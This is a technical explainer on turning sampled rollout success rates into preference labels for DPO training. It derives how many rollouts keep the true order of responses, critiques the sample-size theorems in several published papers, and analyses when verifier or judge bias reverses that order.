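# When noisy sampled success rates preserve the true ordering of responses

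## How sampled success rates become preference labels

Preference training teaches a language model from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Originally, people read both responses and labelled them. In mathematics, programming and other fields where a program can check results, developers can instead label pairs by counting successes. A model continues from each response several times, a program checks how each continuation ends, and the response with more successes is labelled preferred.

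These labels need no human judge, but they depend partly on chance, since a second batch of continuations from the same two responses can give different counts and sometimes the opposite label. Whether a label matches the true ordering depends on the number of continuations, the gap between the two responses' true success rates, and any faults in the model that writes the continuations or the program that checks them.

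### From a prompt to a label

The procedure starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem, and two responses that a model can continue. A finished solution needs only one check of its answer, so sampling matters mostly for unfinished text, such as half a solution, one reasoning step, or a single token (the word or word fragment a model generates at each step).

A model writes K separate continuations of the first response, with enough randomness that they differ. Each continuation is called a rollout, and the model is called the rollout model or, in many papers, the completer. A verifier scores each rollout 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. For a mathematics problem, the verifier usually compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it runs tests. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by K. The developer repeats this process for the second response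 and labels the response with the higher estimate as preferred. If the estimates are equal, the developer can discard the pair or record a tie.

The quantity behind the count is the success rate, the probability that a rollout from the response ends in success. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, give a definition that, in slightly different letters, reads

$$p(y) = \Pr_{c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y)}\big[V(x, y \oplus c) = 1\big].$$

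Here x is the prompt, y is the response, c is a continuation sampled from the rollout model π, and V is the verifier, which checks the response joined to its continuation.

A success rate depends on the model π and the test V as well as the response, so it does not measure whether the response is correct as it stands. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. They searched solutions for "pivotal" tokens, after which the probability of success jumps or drops. In one example, they used 529 independent completions after each token to track GPT-4o's chance of solving a mathematics problem. It began at 31%, and the single token "negative" moved the solution from possible failure to likely success. For phi-4's training, they made preference pairs from such tokens, preferring one that raised the success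 rate over one that lowered it. In one pair, both options were valid algebra, but the model finished the problem more reliably after cross-multiplying than after multiplying both sides by each denominator separately.

Because the success rate varies with the model and the test, a claim about which response is better must specify both. A response's true success rate is its rate under a stated target model (usually the model in training) and a faultless verifier. The true order ranks the responses by this rate, and the gap, Δ, is the difference between the two true rates. The bias of an estimate is its expected value minus the true success rate, which is the error that would remain after averaging over endless repetitions of the sampling. A reversal is a label that prefers the response with the lower true success rate. An estimator preserves the order if its estimates rank the responses as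 the true rates do, either in expectation or with a stated probability.

### Two responses and eight rollouts

Suppose that response A leads to success 70% of the time and response B 50% of the time, so A ranks first in the true order by a gap of 0.2. The developer knows neither rate and draws eight rollouts from each response. Eight is a common number. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) uses it, and *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) bases its labels for reasoning steps on at least eight completions. Here are three results the developer might get.

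| Rollouts from A | Rollouts from B | Estimated success rates | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 (6 of 8) | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 (4 of 8) | A 0.750, B 0.500 | A preferred, correct |
| 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 (5 of 8) | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 (5 of 8) | A 0.625, B 0.625 | tie |
| 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 (5 of 8) | 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 (6 of 8) | A 0.625, B 0.750 | B preferred, reversal |

The reversal in the bottom row can occur even when the verifier is perfect and the rollout model is the target model itself. It happens whenever B gets at least one more success than A in the sampled rollouts.

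The reversal can happen without bias. Over many batches of eight rollouts, the estimates for A average its true success rate of 0.7. No single batch can give 0.7, because eight rollouts yield only multiples of one eighth. The nearest possible values are 0.625 and 0.750.

Zhou and colleagues train their model, which scores partial solutions, on comparisons rather than on the measured values themselves, because rollout noise can obscure small differences and values from different problems are not comparable. They compare partial solutions to the same problem and require a margin, the smallest estimated difference at which a pair counts as a preference. They label each pair a win for either side or a tie, or discard it.

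### What the training loss takes from the pair

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a widely used way to train on such pairs. Earlier methods first fitted a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. This step relied on the Bradley–Terry model, in which response w is preferred to response l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Earlier methods then used reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high reward, with a penalty for straying from the reference model, a fixed copy of the starting model.

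Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model with a substitution. The best possible model π under the two-stage objective satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z depends on the prompt alone. When one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, the Z terms cancel. The difference contains only probabilities that the two language models assign. For any response y, let h be the log ratio of those probabilities, which is positive when the model in training finds y likelier than the reference model does:

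$$h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The model being trained is π_θ, the preferred response is y_w, and the rejected response is y_l. The average is over all pairs in the data.

This expression uses only the prompt, the winner and the loser of each pair, not their estimated success rates. The entry is (x, A, B) whether A beats B by six successes to four or by eight to zero, so the loss and gradient are the same in both cases. If sampling noise reverses the order, the entry becomes (x, B, A), and training pushes the model towards the worse response.

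The gradient weights pairs by the model's own probabilities, not by the rollout counts. Up to a constant factor, each pair's weight is σ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the preferred one's, where the implicit reward is β times the log ratio in the loss. At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5 and loss 0.693. If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the preferred response's implicit reward becomes 0.5 higher than the rejected one's. The loss then falls to 0.474 and the weight to 0.378.

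The size of the difference between two success rates can still matter indirectly. A developer who applies a margin uses the estimated difference to choose which pairs to include. A single label records only the direction of the difference, but if the same two responses were labeled many times, each time from fresh rollouts, the share of labels in each direction would give some information about its size.

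Some variants include the size of the difference between responses in the loss. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that most methods treat all pairs alike and list several exceptions. One exception, ODPO, requires the preferred response to lead by an offset that grows with the strength of the preference. Step-APO, a method in *CPL* (2024), adds an estimate of each step's advantage to the DPO loss. With these losses, an error in the estimated size alters training even when the order is right.

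### Preferences between single steps

The first error in a long solution often comes midway, so rejecting the whole text also penalises the correct steps before it. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies the DPO loss to one reasoning step at a time. The prompt becomes the problem plus the correct steps so far, and the preference pair is two candidates for the next step. In one example, the problem is to find the smallest positive x for which x + 4609 leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. After three correct steps reach −2505, the rejected step miscalculates −2505 + 12 · 210 as 30, while the preferred step correctly finds the remainder 3.

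Lai and colleagues label steps without comparing two success rates. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step in a failed solution, and that step becomes the rejected one. The model then writes new continuations from the steps before it, and the preferred step is the first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer. A right answer can follow from a wrong step, so they filter out some of these cases. Later pipelines, including that of Xiong and colleagues, keep the step-level loss but choose the preferred and rejected steps by estimated success.

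### Accuracy, order and learning

In the running example, the accuracy of an estimate, the correctness of the order and the effect on the trained model can each change without any change in the other two, though people easily confuse them.

Suppose that a weak rollout model halves every success rate, so that the estimates average 0.35 for A and 0.25 for B. They are badly calibrated: a response with an estimate of 0.35 really succeeds twice as often. In expectation they nevertheless put A first, which is all that the standard DPO loss requires of them. Now take another estimator whose values average 0.58 for A and 0.60 for B. Its errors, 0.12 and 0.10, are less than half as large, and it puts B first. Judged by average error the second estimator looks much better, and for labelling this pair it is worse than useless. (The halved estimates do pay a price, since they shrink the gap to 0.1 and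 leave more room for reversals by chance.)

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses the term order consistency for the general point that a reward used to choose among responses needs to match the true reward only up to a monotonic transformation, one that never swaps the order of two values. Xiong and colleagues likewise aim for correct comparisons between steps that share a prefix, without requiring calibrated probabilities. Zhou and colleagues apply a simple transformation of this kind when they subtract from each success rate the rate at which the same model solves the problem from scratch, and call the result gain. For any one model, this cannot change the order of two partial solutions to the same problem, because the same number is subtracted from both. However, they then average normalised gains over several small models, and the average can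 order two partial solutions differently from one of those models.

Even when the label is correct, the trained model may rank the two responses incorrectly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured how often a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). Most of the preference-trained models they tested did so for less than 60% of pairs in common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO reached 42% on one validation set, where perfect optimisation would have given 99% at the median of the β values they tried.

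Part of the explanation lies in the reference model. If a share α of labels favours w over l, and those labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, then perfect optimisation yields

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the last factor is about 58. If the rejected response is 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model, perfect training reduces that ratio to about 17, so the trained model still ranks the pair wrongly. This dependence on the reference model follows from the loss, so it applies both to whole responses and to short reasoning steps labelled by rollouts. The measured percentages come from judgments of whole responses and may not carry over to those steps.

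Training can also go wrong by making both responses less likely. The loss depends on a difference, so it still falls as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models*, saw the probability of preferred solutions drop when they trained Gemma-2B with DPO. The pairs were the model's own solutions to grade-school word problems, labelled by whether the final answer was right. Accuracy was 31.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 28.0% with DPO. DPO was only a baseline for their proposed method, and the models were small. Lai and colleagues, who trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on single steps, gained between 1 and 3 percentage points on the MATH benchmark in every case they report.

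## How many samples put responses in the right order

If the rollout model is the target model, the verifier makes no mistakes, and the rollouts are independent, then the estimated success rates are unbiased, and wrong labels come only from chance variation in a small number of rollouts. How often wrong labels occur depends on the number of rollouts K, the gap Δ, and where the two success rates lie between 0 and 1.

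### The exact error with a few rollouts

The number of successes in K independent rollouts follows the binomial distribution. If response A has success rate p and response B has a lower rate q, the probability that A gets more successes than B is

$$\Pr(A \text{ leads}) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i} \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} \binom{K}{j} q^j (1-q)^{K-j}.$$

The outer sum runs over A's possible counts, and the inner sum over the smaller counts that B could have at the same time.

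In the running example, p = 0.7, q = 0.5 and K = 8. A gets exactly six successes with probability 29.6%, and B gets exactly four with probability 27.3%, so a result of six to four occurs in 8.1% of batches. Summing over every combination in which A leads gives 72.0%, while the two tie in 14.3% of batches and B leads in 13.7%. A gap of 20 percentage points is large for two continuations of the same solution, yet with eight rollouts each, the sampled success rates fail to put them in the right order in 28% of batches.

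More rollouts help, though slowly at first. The last column of this table gives the upper limit from Hoeffding's bound, derived below.

| Rollouts per response | A leads | Tie | B leads | Tie or reversal | Hoeffding's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72.0% | 14.3% | 13.7% | 28.0% | 72.6% |
| 16 | 84.0% | 7.2% | 8.7% | 16.0% | 52.7% |
| 32 | 93.7% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 27.8% |
| 64 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 7.7% |

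A tie counts as a failure here, however the developer handles it, because it leaves the pair unordered. By this definition, 37 is the smallest number of rollouts that brings the failure rate for this pair below 5%.

### A bound that needs only the gap

The exact calculation requires both success rates, but a developer who knew them would not need rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded quantities, gives a limit on the error that depends only on the gap between the two rates.

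Let X₁, …, X_K be the outcomes of A's rollouts and Y₁, …, Y_K those of B's, each 1 or 0. A's lead is S = Σ(Xᵢ − Yᵢ), and the label fails when S ≤ 0. Pick any positive number s. Then S ≤ 0 exactly when e^(−sS) ≥ 1, and the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches 1 is at most its average. Therefore

$$\Pr(S \le 0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-sS}\big] \;=\; \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-sX}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sY}\big]\Big)^{K}.$$

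The equality relies on independence twice over: among the rollouts of each response, and between the rollouts of A and those of B.

The next step limits the two averages. For any random quantity Z confined to an interval of width w,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(Z-\mathbb{E}Z)}\big] \le e^{s^2w^2/8}.$$

To see why, take the logarithm of the left side as a function of s. At s = 0 its value and its slope are both zero. Its second derivative is everywhere the variance of some quantity confined to the same interval, and such a variance cannot exceed w²/4. Integrating twice gives s²w²/8. A rollout scores 0 or 1, so w = 1, and

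$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-sX}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sY}\big] \le e^{-sp+s^2/8}\cdot e^{sq+s^2/8} = e^{-s\Delta+s^2/4}.$$

The right side is smallest at s = 2Δ, where it equals e^(−Δ²). Raising it to the power K gives

$$\Pr(\text{tie or reversal}) \le e^{-K\Delta^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\Delta^2}$$

rollouts per response are enough, where α now stands for the error rate that the developer will accept. For Δ = 0.2 and α = 0.05 the formula gives 2.996/0.04 = 74.9, or 75 rollouts.

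The 75 rollouts required by the bound are about twice the 37 that this pair needs, and they reduce the pair's actual failure rate to about 0.7%. The bound requires more because it holds for every pair of success rates 0.2 apart. For the same reason, it is a poor estimate of the error at small K. At eight rollouts, it shows only that the failure rate is at most 73%, which is too loose a limit to be of much use.

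The same derivation covers unequal numbers of rollouts, which arise when a search procedure runs more rollouts from promising responses. With K_A rollouts from A and K_B from B, the limit becomes exp(−2Δ²/(1/K_A + 1/K_B)), which depends mostly on the smaller number. If a developer splits 80 rollouts into 8 and 72, the guarantee is the same as for 14.4 rollouts from each response, compared with 40 from each under an even split.

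### Separate bounds and paired rollouts

Many proofs get a weaker result because they treat the two responses separately. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching for Two-Sided Markets Under Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2025) contains a clear example. The paper is about a platform that matches two groups, such as workers and jobs, while the members of one group are still learning their preferences from noisy rewards between 0 and 1. As with sampled success rates, part of the problem is to determine which of two true means is higher from two averages, each taken over the same number of samples.

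The paper's proof uses the fact that A and B can be put in the wrong order only if A's estimate falls at least Δ/2 below its true value or B's estimate rises at least Δ/2 above its own. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of these errors has probability at most exp(−KΔ²/2), so the probability of a wrong order is at most 2exp(−KΔ²/2). For Δ = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this bound requires 185 rollouts per response, compared with 75 from the combined derivation.

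The two arguments differ in what counts as a failure. Suppose A's estimate is 0.59 and B's is 0.48. A's estimate is off by more than Δ/2 = 0.1, which counts as a failure under the separate argument even though A still leads. A reversal or tie requires A's shortfall u and B's excess v to add up to at least Δ. With independent rollouts, the exponents 2Ku² and 2Kv² also add, and their smallest sum under this condition is KΔ², reached when u and v are both Δ/2. The separate argument also includes every case in which only one estimate misses by Δ/2, so its exponent is half as large.

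It has one advantage, which is that it never uses independence between A's rollouts and B's. That matters if a developer pairs them, for instance by giving the i-th rollout from A and the i-th rollout from B the same random seed. The two outcomes may then rise and fall together, and the combined derivation no longer applies. One can instead treat each difference Xᵢ − Yᵢ as a single observation. It lies between −1 and 1, an interval of width 2, so its average exponential is at most e^(−sΔ + s²/2). The best choice is s = Δ, and the result is

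$$\Pr(\text{tie or reversal}) \le e^{-K\Delta^2/2},$$

which calls for 150 pairs of rollouts in the running example. This version needs the pairs to be independent of one another and allows any relation within a pair.

Whether pairing does harm depends on the direction of the correlation. In the most favourable case, A succeeds whenever B does, so B can never lead. With success rates of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, and eight pairs, A then leads 83.2% of the time and the two tie 16.8% of the time (0.8⁸). If the outcomes are instead as negatively correlated as these rates allow, A leads 67.5% of the time and B leads 19.8%.

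The limit exp(−KΔ²) fails when the outcomes of A and B are opposed strongly enough. Suppose A has a success rate of 0.6, B has a success rate of 0.4, and A succeeds exactly when B fails. After 200 pairs, the chance of a tie or reversal is 0.26%, several times the limit of 0.034%. The paired limit, exp(−KΔ²/2), still holds at 1.8%.

Dependence among the rollouts of one response can be worse, and none of these bounds covers it. If every pair of A's rollouts has correlation ρ, the variance of A's estimate is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times its variance under K independent rollouts. At ρ = 0.1, 75 rollouts give an estimate about as precise as nine independent ones would, and no number of rollouts can match more than ten. Such correlation can arise in a tree search, where many continuations of a response share their opening steps. The effective number of independent rollouts is then closer to the number of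 separate openings than to the number of finished solutions.

### Success rates near zero or one

Hoeffding's bound allows for the largest variance that a 0-or-1 outcome can have, 0.25, which occurs at a success rate of one half. On a hard problem most continuations fail, so the variance is far smaller. For example, a response with a 2% success rate has a variance of 0.0196 per rollout.

A sharper limit, usually called a Chernoff bound, comes from the same starting line. Instead of replacing the two averages by a general limit, one can compute them exactly, since each outcome takes only two values:

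$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-sX}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sY}\big] = pq + (1-p)(1-q) + p(1-q)\,e^{-s} + q(1-p)\,e^{s}.$$

Only the last two terms vary with s, and their product does not. Their sum is therefore smallest when they are equal, which happens at e^s = √(p(1−q)/(q(1−p))). Since p is larger than q, this value of s is positive, as the derivation requires. Each of the two terms then equals √(pq(1−p)(1−q)), the whole expression is a perfect square, and

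$$\Pr(\text{tie or reversal}) \le \Big(\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\Big)^{2K}.$$

The quantity in brackets measures how much the two outcome distributions overlap. It equals 1 when p = q and falls as p and q move apart. The table gives the number of rollouts per response that each bound requires for a 5% error.

| Success rates | Gap | Hoeffding | Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.20 | 75 | 71 |
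| 54% and 46% | 0.08 | 469 | 467 |
| 10% and 2% | 0.08 | 469 | 93 |

The extra work gains almost nothing when both success rates are near one half. For rates of 10% and 2%, it cuts the number of rollouts needed to a fifth, or 93, and by symmetry 93 are also enough for 98% and 90%. When both rates are small, the simpler bound exp(−K(√p − √q)²) on the error is nearly as good, giving 99 rollouts for 10% and 2%. The gap alone therefore doesn't determine the difficulty, since an 8-point difference is much easier to detect when one response almost never succeeds than when both succeed about half the time.

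To use this bound, a developer has to know something about the true rates. Knowing that a model rarely solves a certain problem may be enough, if that knowledge comes from data other than the rollouts being compared. Using the estimated rates in place of the true ones would not give a guarantee, because the sampling noise that can reverse the order also distorts the estimates.

Even the smaller requirement far exceeds the number of rollouts commonly used. With eight rollouts each, a response that succeeds 10% of the time leads one that succeeds 2% of the time in only 51% of batches. They tie in 42%, mostly because neither succeeds, and the order reverses in 7%. The chance of failing to put the better response ahead drops to 5% at about 55 rollouts each, so the Chernoff bound still overestimates the number needed.

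### Ordering more than two responses

Developers often sample several responses to one prompt and rank them all by estimated success rate. The whole ranking is correct if each response's estimate exceeds that of the response just below it in the true order. For n responses, this means checking only the n − 1 adjacent pairs instead of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

The probability that at least one adjacent pair fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. This step, called the union bound, holds even though neighbouring comparisons share an estimate and so depend on each other. If Δ is the smallest adjacent gap, the sum is at most (n − 1)exp(−KΔ²), and

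$$K \ge \frac{\ln\big((n-1)/\alpha\big)}{\Delta^2}$$

rollouts per response put all n in the right order with probability at least 1 − α. For four responses spaced 0.2 apart, with α = 0.05, this gives ln(60)/0.04 = 102.4, or 103 rollouts from each. A count over all six pairs would give 120.

Real gaps are uneven, but the formula uses the smallest gap for every comparison. Suppose A and B are joined by a response C that succeeds 85% of the time and a response D that succeeds 20% of the time. The true order is C, A, B, D, with gaps of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, and the formula gives 182 rollouts. Using the actual gaps instead gives 138, the first K at which exp(−0.0225K) + exp(−0.04K) + exp(−0.09K) drops below 0.05. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from comparing C and A. A developer who decided in advance to compare only C and D, which are 0.65 apart, would need just eight rollouts from each.

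Athanasopoulos and colleagues use the same argument from adjacent pairs for their uniform sampling method, which samples every option equally often. For one prompt with n responses, their sample size translates to 2ln(2n/α)/Δ², or 254 rollouts in the evenly spaced example with four responses. This is more than 103 mainly because they treat the two estimates separately. Their method also requires the smallest gap as an input, which a developer doesn't know before measuring success rates. They also offer algorithms that adapt the sampling to the results and don't need the gap in advance.

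The follow-up paper, *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2026), relaxes the requirement in another way. The best stable matching often depends on only part of each preference list, and the sample size can then depend on the smallest gap among the comparisons that affect the matching. Similarly, if training uses preference labels for only some pairs of responses, a near-tie between two responses that are never paired does no harm.

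Ranking many responses takes many rollouts mainly because some of their success rates must be close together, and the formula divides by the square of the smallest gap. The number of responses itself enters only through a logarithm. At a fixed gap of 0.2, going from 2 to 64 responses would raise the requirement from 75 to 179 rollouts per response. But 64 success rates between 0 and 1 cannot all be 0.2 apart. The smallest gap among them is at most 1/63, and at that gap the formula gives 28,335 rollouts per response.

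### What two published theorems assume

Two papers on mathematical reasoning include theorems about how many samples are enough to recover the true order of responses. Both use Hoeffding's inequality, and both rely on an assumption that rollout labels or the system itself may not meet.

*LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for good solutions by repeatedly criticising and rewriting earlier ones. A separate model judges pairs of solutions, answering whether one is better than the other. The system turns these answers into a table of wins, adds the wins that follow by transitivity (if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c), and ranks the solutions by number of wins. In an appendix, Zhang, Wu and colleagues try to prove that the ranks converge to the true ones as the number of samples per pair, T, grows.

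The main proof defines the true probability that solution a beats solution b as exactly 1 if a is better and exactly 0 if it is worse. It then models the T samples as independent draws with that probability. Under this assumption there is no noise. Every draw gives the right answer, one draw per pair is enough, and the sample size in the theorem,

$$T \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{n(n-1)}{\delta},$$

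is valid and pointless. (Here δ is the allowed error and ε is any number below one half.)

A later part of the appendix allows for noise by assuming that each preference probability differs from one half by at least m, and replaces ε in the formula with m. This version is substantive, and its proof is sound if votes are independent and the better solution in each pair is the one preferred with probability above one half. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a majority vote is wrong for one pair, and the union bound extends this to all pairs.

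The result also applies to rollouts if we convert them into votes. Each round uses one rollout from A and one from B, and if exactly one succeeds, that response gets a vote. With success rates of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, half of the rounds produce a vote, and A wins 70% of the votes, so m = 0.2. For two responses and a 5% error, the formula gives 47 votes, which takes about 94 rollouts from each response, comparable to the 75 needed with direct counting.

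The system Zhang and colleagues describe reads each preference from the probabilities that the comparing model assigns to its possible answers, instead of taking T votes. Reading them again would give the same number, so there is no sampling noise for repetition to remove. If the model assigns a higher probability to the worse of two solutions, repeating the comparison won't correct the error. The theorem shows that majority voting recovers an order when each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, but it doesn't show that this model's judgments meet that condition. The claim that the sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of solutions also assumes that m stays fixed, but more solutions usually mean more near-ties, which make m smaller.

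In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, a model writes eight solutions to each problem, each using a different strategy, and a judge model scores every solution between 0 and 1. The paper's theorem concerns recovering the order of n solutions to each of N problems. The number of yes-or-no comparisons needed grows as Nn² log n when pairs are chosen at random, while the number of scores needed grows as Nn. Both counts leave out a further term for learning a general reward function. For n = 8, according to the paper, the pairwise method needs about 24 times as many comparisons as the other method needs scores.

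The proof for scores sorts them, which works because it assumes that each score is the true value and that scores vary continuously, so ties have probability zero. Estimated success rates meet neither condition, and with eight rollouts the running example produces a tie 14.3% of the time. The sample count also treats each score as one observation, but a success rate accurate enough to sort by requires dozens or hundreds of rollouts. The theorem therefore does not establish how many rollouts a label needs.

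An appendix to the same paper adds noise, assuming that each score is within δ of the true one. If the gap between two solutions exceeds 2δ, noise cannot reverse their order, because the two errors together change the gap by at most 2δ. This part of the argument is correct and needs no probability theory. For smaller gaps, the proof averages m fresh scores of each solution and applies Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that the average difference is off from the true one by ε or more is then at most 2exp(−mε²/(8δ²)). The constant 8 applies to paired observations, and drawing scores independently for the two solutions would improve it to 4.

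The averaging step also has a gap. Bounded errors need not average to zero, and averaging does not remove a bias that differs between two solutions. If a judge always scores a wordy solution 0.1 too high, the errors are bounded, but an accurately scored solution that is better by 0.05 will always rank below it. The step is valid if the errors have the same mean for both solutions, but the theorem does not state this condition.

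The paper also underestimates the effect of noise. It derives δ ≈ 0.17 from the standard deviation of 0.087 found when the judge scored 200 solutions five times each. Repeated scoring by one judge measures its inconsistency but not any bias that persists across scorings. Even if δ is only about 0.17, the order is safe only for gaps above 0.34, and the average gap between the best and worst strategies for a problem was 0.30.

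For an accuracy of 0.05, the paper estimates that noise adds 5,202 samples to a base of 10,800, or about 48%. That calculation counts the repeated scores once per problem, although each problem has eight solutions. Counting all eight gives 41,616 added samples, nearly four times the base. With the constants from the paper's inequality and a 5% error, each solution would need 342 scores, or about 1.2 million for all 3,600 solutions. The paper's conclusion that noise adds only modestly to the number of samples needed depends on these numbers, but its training results do not.

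### Why no fixed number covers every gap

Every sample size above has the squared gap in the denominator. For a 5% error probability, Hoeffding's bound gives 300 rollouts per response at a gap of 0.1, 1,199 at 0.05 and 29,958 at 0.01. This growth comes from the problem itself, so a better proof would not avoid it.

For any number of rollouts K, a small enough gap between p and q brings the chance of a correct label below one half. When p = q, A and B are equally likely to lead, and because they sometimes tie, each leads less than half the time. The probability that A leads changes smoothly with p, so it remains below one half when p is only slightly higher than q. With eight rollouts and both rates close to one half, each response leads 40.2% of the time, and the rest are ties. With 75 rollouts, each leads 46.7% of the time.

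Any other rule for ordering responses from the same counts has the same limitation. When the gap between A's and B's success rates is small enough, swapping the two rates barely changes the probabilities of the possible counts. A rule that is nearly always right about the original pair must then be nearly always wrong about the swapped pair.

The difference between two estimated success rates has a standard deviation of √(v/K), where v = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). For a 5% chance of misordering the responses, the gap Δ must be about 1.64 times that standard deviation, so K is roughly 2.7v/Δ². When both rates are near one half, v is about 0.5 and K is about 1.35/Δ², compared with 3.0/Δ² from Hoeffding's bound. This calculation requires a little less than half as many rollouts as the bound, but halving the gap still quadruples the number.

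*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to rank language models by their average usefulness to people with different tastes. Each user compares two models d times on one task. The paper proves that, even with unlimited users, d must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ) for any method to recover the ranking, where Δ is the smallest gap in average usefulness. The chance of winning a comparison is a curved function of the difference in usefulness, so averaging single votes over many users can favour the wrong model. Rollouts avoid this problem because the success rate is itself the quantity of interest, and a plain average estimates it without distortion. The number of rollouts needed still scales with 1/Δ², as does the number of users and tasks that Aiyer and Shao's methods need.

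Hoeffding's bound also gives the smallest gap that a fixed budget covers. With K rollouts, it guarantees the correct order with at least 95% probability for gaps of at least √(3.0/K). This minimum gap is 0.61 for eight rollouts, 0.22 for 64, and 0.075 for the 529 completions per token in the phi-4 report's GPT-4o example. For smaller gaps, the bound guarantees less than 95%, but the actual share of correct labels can be above or below 95%. In the running example, where the gap is 0.2, the share is 72% with eight rollouts and 98.8% with 64.

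## Which errors in the estimator keep the order and which reverse it

The sample sizes above assume that the estimated success rates are right on average, but in practice they often aren't. An answer checker may reject correct answers in an unusual format, a weak set of tests may pass faulty code, and the model that writes the rollouts may be stronger or weaker than the target model. Some of these errors preserve the order of two responses and others reverse it, and an error's size alone does not determine which.

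### The difference between two biases

Suppose that A is truly better than B, so that p − q = Δ is positive. If the estimates have biases b_A and b_B, their expected values are p + b_A and q + b_B, which differ by

$$(p+b_A)-(q+b_B)=\Delta-(b_B-b_A).$$

This difference is the measured gap. The expected order is correct exactly when the measured gap is positive, meaning that B's bias exceeds A's by less than the true gap (b_B − b_A < Δ).

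This explains why one faulty estimator in the running example keeps the order and the other reverses it. Halving every success rate gives biases of −0.35 for A and −0.25 for B. These differ by 0.10, half the true gap between A and B, so A stays ahead. The other estimator has smaller biases, −0.12 for A and +0.10 for B, but they differ by 0.22, slightly more than the gap of 0.20, so it puts B first.

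*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same failure for human ratings. In a common model of such ratings, a person's score for an action is the true reward plus a bias specific to that action plus random noise. If the biases give a worse action a higher expected score than the best one, no amount of data identifies the best action.

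The exact condition and the derivations below that cite no source follow from the definitions and Hoeffding's bound. No other published theorem supports them.

### Three conditions that keep the expected order

A developer rarely knows the two biases, but the expected order holds under any one of three assumptions: equal bias, a common distortion, or bounded bias.

If two responses have the same bias, b_A = b_B, the biases cancel and the measured gap equals the true one. The bias can be equal for a pair of responses but not for every response, because success rates can't go below 0 or above 1. For example, a verifier that adds 0.1 to a rate of 0.5 cannot add 0.1 to a rate of 0.95.

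Sometimes a developer can design the comparison so that the biases cancel. A language model that compares two solutions directly, like the comparing model in LLaMA-Berry, may favour whichever solution it reads first. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports position effects of about 1 to 2.4 for some judges, on the scale of reward differences in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the effect is 2 and the better solution has a reward 0.5 higher. The judge prefers the better solution with probability σ(2.5), or 92%, when it comes first, and σ(−1.5), or 18%, when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 55%, which still favours the better solution. *DIAL* (2026) shows that in a model of this kind the averaged preference always has the right direction, although its size is wrong (without the position effect it would be 62%). Swapping the order does not remove a preference for long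 solutions, because a solution's length is the same in both positions.

If the expected estimate of every response is the same strictly increasing function m(p) of its true success rate p, the expected estimates have the same order as the true rates, however small the gap. Multiplying every rate by the same positive factor, such as one half, is one example. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) uses this to rank options from estimates that are all wrong by the same unknown factor.

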